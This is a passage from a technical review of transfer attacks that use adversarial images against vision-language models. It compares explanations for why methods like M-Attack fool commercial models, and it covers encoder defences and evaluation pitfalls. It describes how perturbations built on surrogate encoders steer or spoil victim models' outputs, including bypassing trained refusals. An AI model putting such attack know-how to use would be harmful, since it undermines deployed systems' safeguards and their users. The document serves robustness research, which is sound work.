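An adversarial image changes the input, so two vision-language models with identical outputs would respond to it identically, however different their internal representations. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image nevertheless acts like a change to the representation, because the adapter inserts its features among the language model's internal vectors. As evidence, they compared how adapter-based models represented a set of 100 images. No two models had similar representations just after the adapter, but models that shared a language model had similar ones in the final layer. They also found that perturbations transferred when applied just after the adapter and optimised only on the language model. These results suggest that the adapter and the stages before it are the obstacle to transfer.

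### Why feature matching can avoid the problem

Feature matching also uses an internal representation, yet M-Attack transfers. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because feature matching carries only pixels from one model to another, never an internal vector. Suppose the victim's embeddings are a rotated copy of the surrogate's. Rotation doesn't change the angle between two vectors, so

$$\cos\big(Q^{-1}f(x+\delta),\, Q^{-1}f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big) = \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big).$$

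The match transfers fully, even though a vector added to the surrogate's embedding would be almost useless on the victim. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, but the example shows that feature matching requires the encoders to represent the same pictures as similar, not to use the same coordinates.

The adapter is also less of an obstacle to an attack that targets the embedding. It was trained to pass on the content of ordinary photographs, so if the adversarial image has an embedding close to that of a dog photograph, the adapter should give the language model a usable representation of a dog. An output-level attack can use any encoder output that makes one particular adapter and language model produce the chosen text, including outputs that no photograph would give. A different adapter may not turn the same encoder output into anything meaningful.

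Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found some evidence that output-level attacks do produce unusual features. They attacked LLaVA with full knowledge of its weights and compared the features of each adversarial image with those of the original, just after the adapter. The cosine similarity was 0.53, and adding random noise to the adversarial image raised it to 0.71. Noise also moved the features of adversarial images much further than those of ordinary images. It restored much of LLaVA's accuracy even when the attacker had averaged the loss over noisy views, so this augmentation didn't make the adversarial images robust to noise. Malik and colleagues caution, however, that adding noise fails as a defence against an attacker who fully adapts to it.

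M-Attack's images seem sturdier, since 91% still worked on GPT-4o after JPEG compression. The contrast is only suggestive, because compression may disturb images less than the noise, and the experiments had different victims and goals. The goals also matter for transfer, because Schaeffer and colleagues needed the victim to do something its developers had trained it to refuse, while M-Attack only needs the victim to describe what it detects. A description could transfer where a harmful answer doesn't, even if the encoder and adapter treat both images the same way.

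The rotation argument also can't explain why AttackVLM transfers so poorly. Like M-Attack, it matches embeddings, but it doesn't use crops or an ensemble, and it succeeded on at most 5% of images against the six newest commercial models. Comparing embeddings instead of output text is clearly not enough for transfer, because the match also has to hold on other encoders.

### Which parts of the image the language model uses

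Even if the victim's encoder responds as the attacker hopes, the language model may rely on other parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues selected the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model and measured the overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap between LLaVA and two CLIP encoders was 0.11. Between CLIP and SigLIP, a contrastive encoder from Google, it was 0.10 or 0.16, depending on the CLIP version. Two random selections would have an overlap of about 0.11, so the measured overlaps were little higher than chance.

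The result for LLaVA is odd, because LLaVA-1.5's own encoder is a version of CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the encoders in the comparison. The language model may use different patches from those that dominate the encoder's summary of the image. Or the importance maps may be a poor guide to what either model uses. Attacks built on CLIP do transfer to LLaVA, so low overlap in these maps can't rule out transfer.

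Agreement was better when Zhang and colleagues used a caption to choose the patches. The method they used, Grad-ECLIP, finds the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between an image and its caption. These patches overlapped with LLaVA's most important patches by 0.22, so a little over a third of each set was in the other. Masking the Grad-ECLIP patches also removed more of the original keywords from a model's description than masking the same number of random patches.

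Their attack concentrates the perturbation on these regions and tries to spoil the description without steering it toward any particular content. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 55% of images against LLaVA, 39% against Qwen2.5-VL and 41% against InternVL3. VT-Attack, the best earlier method in the comparison, succeeded on 46%, 31% and 32% respectively. As we might expect, LLaVA was the easiest to fool, since it uses a CLIP encoder like the surrogate's.

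The gains might come partly from larger local changes, as well as from better placement. The attack treats the budget of 8 as an average, allowing more change in regions linked to the caption and less elsewhere. By its formula, if those regions covered a fifth of the image evenly, their pixels could change by up to 33.6 and all others by only 1.6. The larger changes could improve transfer even if the victim's language model didn't favour those regions.

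Success rates still varied between victim models when every attack used random transformations and three CLIP surrogates. With this setup, Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 80% of images against GPT-4o, 82% against GPT-5.4 and 67% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates aren't comparable with M-Attack's, because spoiling a description is easier than replacing it with a chosen one, as M-Attack tries to do.

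Models use different parts of an image, which suggests another possible benefit of source-side crops for feature matching. If the target's content appears in many parts of the image, the attack depends less on which patches the victim uses. M-Attack's large crops limit this benefit because they favour the centre of the image.

### Reasoning in the language model

Longer reasoning has made little difference to attack success so far, though it might help a language model detect that something is wrong with the image. Li and colleagues' success rate was 37% on Claude 3.7 and 35% on its reasoning version. On Gemini 2.0, the corresponding rates were 78% and 81%. They suggest that the models in each pair have similar vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text. On GPT-5, M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% at low reasoning effort to 93% at high effort, a difference within the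 margin of error for 100 images.

Zhao and colleagues also tested M-Attack-V2 on OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images as well as text, and the attack succeeded on 98% of images. In some answers, o3 mentioned suspicious visual artefacts but still described the content of the target image. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the lower success rates on the GPT-6 models, which all ran at low reasoning effort, but other changes to the language model might.

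### Victims with adversarially trained encoders

Malik and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with encoders trained partly on adversarial images. Their attacks used the full model's weights and aimed to make its captions worse. The table gives average scores on two captioning datasets, where a higher score means the captions are closer to ones written by people.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Standard attack, ε = 8 | Stronger attack, ε = 8 |
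|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, which stays close to CLIP's embeddings | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| Adversarially trained on many captioned images | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

The last encoder lost little accuracy on ordinary images and kept much of it under attack. Attacks aimed at producing a specific caption nearly always succeeded against standard CLIP but mostly failed against this encoder. FARE was partly resistant at a budget of 4 but mostly failed at 8.

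Robustness depended much more on the encoder than on the language model. When Malik and colleagues kept standard CLIP and trained the adapter and language model on adversarial images, the score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to zero. With the best robust encoder, the same training raised the score under the stronger attack only from 41.6 to 43.5.

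These experiments didn't test images built on separate surrogates. But an attacker with the victim's weights could always submit an image built on CLIP, so the best attack with those weights must be at least as good as the best transfer attack with the same goal and budget. If strong attacks with the weights usually fail, transfer attacks should usually fail too. However, gradient-based attacks don't always find the best image, and Malik and colleagues tested targeted attacks only at budgets of 4 and 8, while M-Attack normally uses 16.

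FARE's training keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's on ordinary photographs, yet it responds less to adversarial changes. Two encoders that embed unaltered photographs similarly may therefore react differently to a perturbation, which also complicates the idea that feature matching transfers because encoders represent images alike. Adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients align less with those of ordinarily trained classifiers. If the same is true of contrastive encoders, standard CLIP would be a poor surrogate for a victim with a robust encoder, whatever augmentation the attack used.

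## Telling the explanations apart

Adding source-side crops to M-Attack changes almost every quantity the four explanations refer to. The finished image matches the target image less closely on the surrogates, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Its similarity to the target image probably varies less from crop to crop, which is a form of flatness. The gradient previously had no sampling noise and now has a great deal, and its mean points in a new direction that may be closer to other models' gradients. Transfer also improves, so it will correlate with several of these quantities whichever one causes the improvement.

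Attacks designed around different explanations can also have nearly the same success rate. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP, which looks for flat regions, averaged 53.6% over 13 models, variance tuning averaged 52.7%, and momentum alone averaged 38.3%. These averages include the surrogate, which all three attacks fooled almost every time. RAP did better than variance tuning on VGG-16 (87.8% against 70.8%) but worse on ViT (23.8% against 31.9%). The two methods may therefore work differently, but success rates can't show how.

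Changing the surrogate causes the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that penalising a surrogate's input gradients during training smoothed its loss more than sharpness-aware minimisation did, but didn't always improve transfer more, because the two methods also affected gradient alignment differently. An earlier large study they cite concluded that such factors interact so chaotically that only trial and error can produce a good surrogate. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, and recommend combining the two training methods.

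### A model with three parts

A small model can show what averaging over views does and doesn't remove. Suppose that the gradient from one view is

$$g = a\,p + b\,q + \xi.$$

The direction $p$ also works on the victim, while $q$ is the same in every view but works only on the surrogate. Both have length 1, so $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the part shared with the victim and the surrogate-only part. The noise $\xi$ differs from view to view, averages to zero and has an expected squared length of $s$, which is the gradient variance over views. The three parts are orthogonal.

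Averaging $K$ independent views divides $s$ by $K$ and leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the shared direction is then about

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + s/K}}.$$

The table gives this cosine for $a = 1$ and $s = 45$.

| Surrogate-only part | One view | Ten views | Unlimited views |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2$ | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| $b = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

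With $b = 2$, the cosine can't exceed 0.45 however many views the attack averages, because averaging doesn't remove surrogate-only features that are stable across views. Halving $b$ raises the limit to 0.71, but with a single view it barely changes the cosine, because noise dominates the gradient. A method that removes surrogate-only features could therefore look useless in a noisy attack and valuable in one that averages many views.

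Zhao and colleagues describe the mean gradient over crops as the signal that puts the target image's content into the source image. But they compute this mean on the surrogates, so in this model it equals $ap + bq$, which includes the surrogate-only part.

The similarity between successive gradients, which they also measured, can't separate the two parts either. In the model it is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b^2+s/K}.$$

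With ten views, halving the surrogate-only part from $b = 2$ to $b = 1$ lowers the similarity between successive gradients from 0.53 to 0.31, even though each gradient is now closer to the shared direction. M-Attack-V2's higher similarity between steps is therefore evidence that averaging removed noise, but not that the victim shares the remaining direction.

The model helps interpret the crop ablation, in which matching whole images transferred worst. A whole-image gradient has no noise over views ($s = 0$), so noise cannot explain the poor transfer. If the cosine with the shared direction determines transfer, the ratio of the surrogate-only part to the shared part must be larger for the whole-image gradient than for the mean gradient over crops, as the shared-features explanation predicts. However, crops may also help in ways the model omits, such as making the image robust to the victim's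 resizing.

The values of $a$, $b$ and $s$ are illustrative, and the model covers a single step. Real attacks take many steps, over which all three quantities change. The model has no curvature, so it can't represent flatness or the possibility that a direction stops helping after a short distance. It also leaves out the sign function and the correlated noise from shared target crops.

Whether a feature is shared also depends on the victim model. If ALBEF and TCL have a feature that CLIP lacks, an ALBEF gradient along that feature belongs to $a$ when the victim is TCL and to $b$ when it is CLIP.

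### Equal computation

Noise across views falls as the total number of gradients rises, so a fair test of any explanation has to give each attack the same number of gradients. Studies more often give each attack the same number of steps. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and argued that this makes comparisons unfair, because some attacks do far more computation per step.

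Researchers tested 11 transfer attacks designed to make DenseNet-201 give a chosen wrong label. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with resizing and padding. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images, it did better. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% once it had enough steps. A comparison at a small, fixed number of steps may therefore measure how quickly an attack progresses rather than how well its finished images transfer.

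Suya and colleagues recommend running every attack until its success on victims levels off and comparing attacks by running time. Running time is a sensible measure for an attacker, but the number of gradients computed is better for explaining transfer, because running time also depends on the hardware.

Their results also show why the surrogate's loss is a poor guide to overfitting. Attacks reached nearly 100% success on the surrogates almost at once, but their success on victims kept rising for much longer. In the DenseNet-201 test, one attack's success on the victim levelled off after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, while its surrogate loss was still improving slightly. When the same attack only had to cause any wrong label on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, its success peaked at around ten steps, although the surrogate loss kept improving.

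The overfitting explanation predicts this kind of peak. But the attack peaked early on one victim and levelled off late on the other, so the number of steps alone can't explain the results. The two tests also had different goals, which may account for some of the difference.

### Baselines, floors and repeat runs

Comparisons can also be unequal because one attack has surrogates that the other lacks. ODS-RGF, which Suya and colleagues re-examined, queries the victim repeatedly and uses surrogates to choose its queries. Its original evaluation compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates, used them to build adversarial images, and queried the victim only about images that failed to transfer. Square Attack's average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF. Both attacks use the victim's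 answers, but better surrogates can give a transfer attack an unfair advantage in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack-V2 on MPCAttack's encoders, so its higher success rates on the GPT-6 models can't be due to different encoders. The number of gradients could still explain them.

Some reported improvements disappear when attacks are tested under the same settings. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the older momentum attack averaged 38.3%. A newer attack that adds the Adam optimiser averaged 36.3%, and another newer method also averaged 38.3%.

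Success rates also need to be compared with the score that unaltered images would get. The plain iterative attack scored 39.7% on the benchmark's adversarially trained victim and momentum scored 40.6%, though momentum helped much more on most other victims. The benchmark counts every adversarial image that the victim misclassifies, and the victim would probably have misclassified much of this 40% without an attack. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in their retrieval tests by counting only images and captions that the victim matched correctly before the attack.

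In their tests on vision-language models, it is less certain what success rate an attack with no effect would get. An attack counts as successful if the similarity between image and description falls below the average for unaltered images. If those similarities were spread evenly around their average, half of the unaltered images would count as successes. On Claude 3.5, DeBias-Attack scored 67.7% and an earlier attack scored 52.7%, so the earlier attack may have had little effect. But DeBias-Attack scored only 10.5% on BLIP-2, so the rate for an attack with no effect must be far from 50% on at least some models.

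Keyword matching can also register matches when an attack fails. AttackVLM rarely succeeded against the six newest commercial models, yet 11–18% of its images matched at least a quarter of the keywords. Some of those matches were probably coincidences.

Results also vary between repeat runs. M-Attack scored 40% on GPT-6.1 Sol in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison and 31% in their step-size test, at what appear to be the same settings. M-Attack-V2's rate on that model ranged from 61% to 69%. Zhao and colleagues used one random seed throughout and queried the newest commercial models with default sampling, so the same image can produce different descriptions. Using 1,000 images would reduce the standard error of a difference between two rates near 50% from about 7 points to about 2, but measuring how much the attack itself varies would require repeated runs.

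### Controls that separate the parts

Adding random noise to the image would test whether crops work by smoothing the surrogate's loss. The smoothing derivation applies to small noise and hardly at all to crops. If smoothing is enough, an attack that averages over noisy copies should gain nearly as much transfer as one that averages over crops. The noise and crops need comparable strength, so one could choose noise that moves the surrogate's embedding as far as an average crop does. A second test would add crops to an attack that already averages over the best level of noise. If transfer still improves greatly, crops must do something besides smoothing.

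Testing on held-out encoders can measure the shared part without a language model. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between single encoders but didn't use such tests to compare cropped and whole-image attacks. That comparison would show whether crops help the match with the target image transfer to other encoders. If similarity on held-out encoders doesn't improve but success on vision-language models does, the benefit must arise later, perhaps in how the victim model resizes or tiles the image.

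One could also compare gradients directly. Suppose that two encoders have shared and surrogate-only parts of the same sizes, with unrelated surrogate-only directions and unrelated noise. The gradient alignment between their averages over many views is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

which is 0.2 for $b = 2$ and 0.5 for $b = 1$. With one view from each encoder, the alignment is about 0.02 in both cases. Measuring alignment on single crops would therefore miss the difference that matters, so a proper test has to average many crops on each encoder, then repeat the measurement with whole images.

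Yu and colleagues did hold out whole families of models. They used each of their four models in turn as the surrogate and tested the images on the other three. Their estimate of the surrogate-only part, which the attack subtracts, didn't depend much on the reference image. With ALBEF as the surrogate and the transformer version of CLIP as the victim, caption-retrieval success was 70.1% with the dataset's average image plus light noise and 68.7% with plain grey plus light noise. We would expect this if the subtracted part reflects the surrogate more than the photographs.

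A third comparison would exchange views for surrogates. If an attack spreads $N$ gradients evenly over $M$ surrogates with unrelated surrogate-only parts, its cosine with the shared direction is about

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/M + s/N}}.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $s = 45$, the formula gives 0.32 for ten gradients on one surrogate and 0.41 for ten gradients spread over ten surrogates. For a hundred gradients, it gives 0.43 and 0.74 respectively. One surrogate with many views should keep up with several surrogates if views act as extra models, but should fall further behind as the number of gradients grows if surrogate-only features limit transfer. Real surrogates often come from the same family and share some peculiarities, so ten CLIP encoders would probably help less than the formula predicts.

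When Zhao and colleagues added two encoders to M-Attack-V2's original four, they also increased the number of gradients per step. Comparing four encoders with six crops each to six encoders with four crops each would keep the total at 24 gradients.

Separating the effect of architecture from that of contrastive training requires a different pair of surrogates. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 comes close, because both are transformers. When OpenAI's 14-pixel CLIP scored images built on two other encoders with 14-pixel patches, those from a LAION-trained CLIP scored 0.44 and those from the large DINOv2 scored 0.26. Images built on OpenAI's 16-pixel CLIP also scored 0.44, so training mattered more than patch size here. However, the comparison does not isolate the training objective, because CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images.

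A better test would compare a transformer trained on ImageNet labels with a CLIP transformer of the same size and patch size. Feature matching works with both because it needs only an embedding. If gradients from different crops are nearly orthogonal in both networks, contrastive training isn't needed to explain the noise. If crops improve transfer much more when CLIP is the surrogate, something in CLIP's training probably matters, but it could be the larger dataset or the use of random crops rather than the contrastive loss. Isolating the loss would require training one architecture twice on the same photographs with the same augmentation, once with labels and once with captions.

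### The explanations compared

The tests in the last column assume that the attacks being compared use the same number of gradients, use the same surrogates unless the test varies them, and run until their success rates level off.

| Explanation | Prediction | Classifier evidence | Encoder evidence | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less overfitting to the surrogate | Transfer peaks and then falls while the surrogate loss improves; augmentation delays the fall | Suya and colleagues found an early peak on an adversarially trained victim and a late plateau on an ordinary one | Whole-image matching fits the surrogates best and transfers worst | Follow similarity on held-out encoders step by step, with and without crops |
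| Flatter regions of the loss | Equally flat images transfer equally well, however the attack found them | RAP and PGN greatly improve transfer without resizing or cropping, but compute more gradients | SimVLA's flatness-seeking optimiser brings small gains | Compare noise with crops, and measure flatness under each |
| Lower gradient variance over views | With the same distribution of views, more views help until the average settles | More noisy copies helped Wu and colleagues' attack, but the noise also smooths the loss | Raising the number of crops from five to 40 added 8–10 points on two GPT-6 models, with no clear trend on the third | Compare ten crops per step with ten times as many smaller one-crop steps |
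| Features the models share | Augmentation raises gradient alignment, and its benefit depends on the surrogate and victim | Zhang and colleagues found that alignment predicts transfer, but did not measure how augmenting the attack changes it | Yu and colleagues improved transfer between families by subtracting a surrogate-only part, without cropping | Measure the alignment of averaged gradients with and without crops, then vary the number of surrogates |
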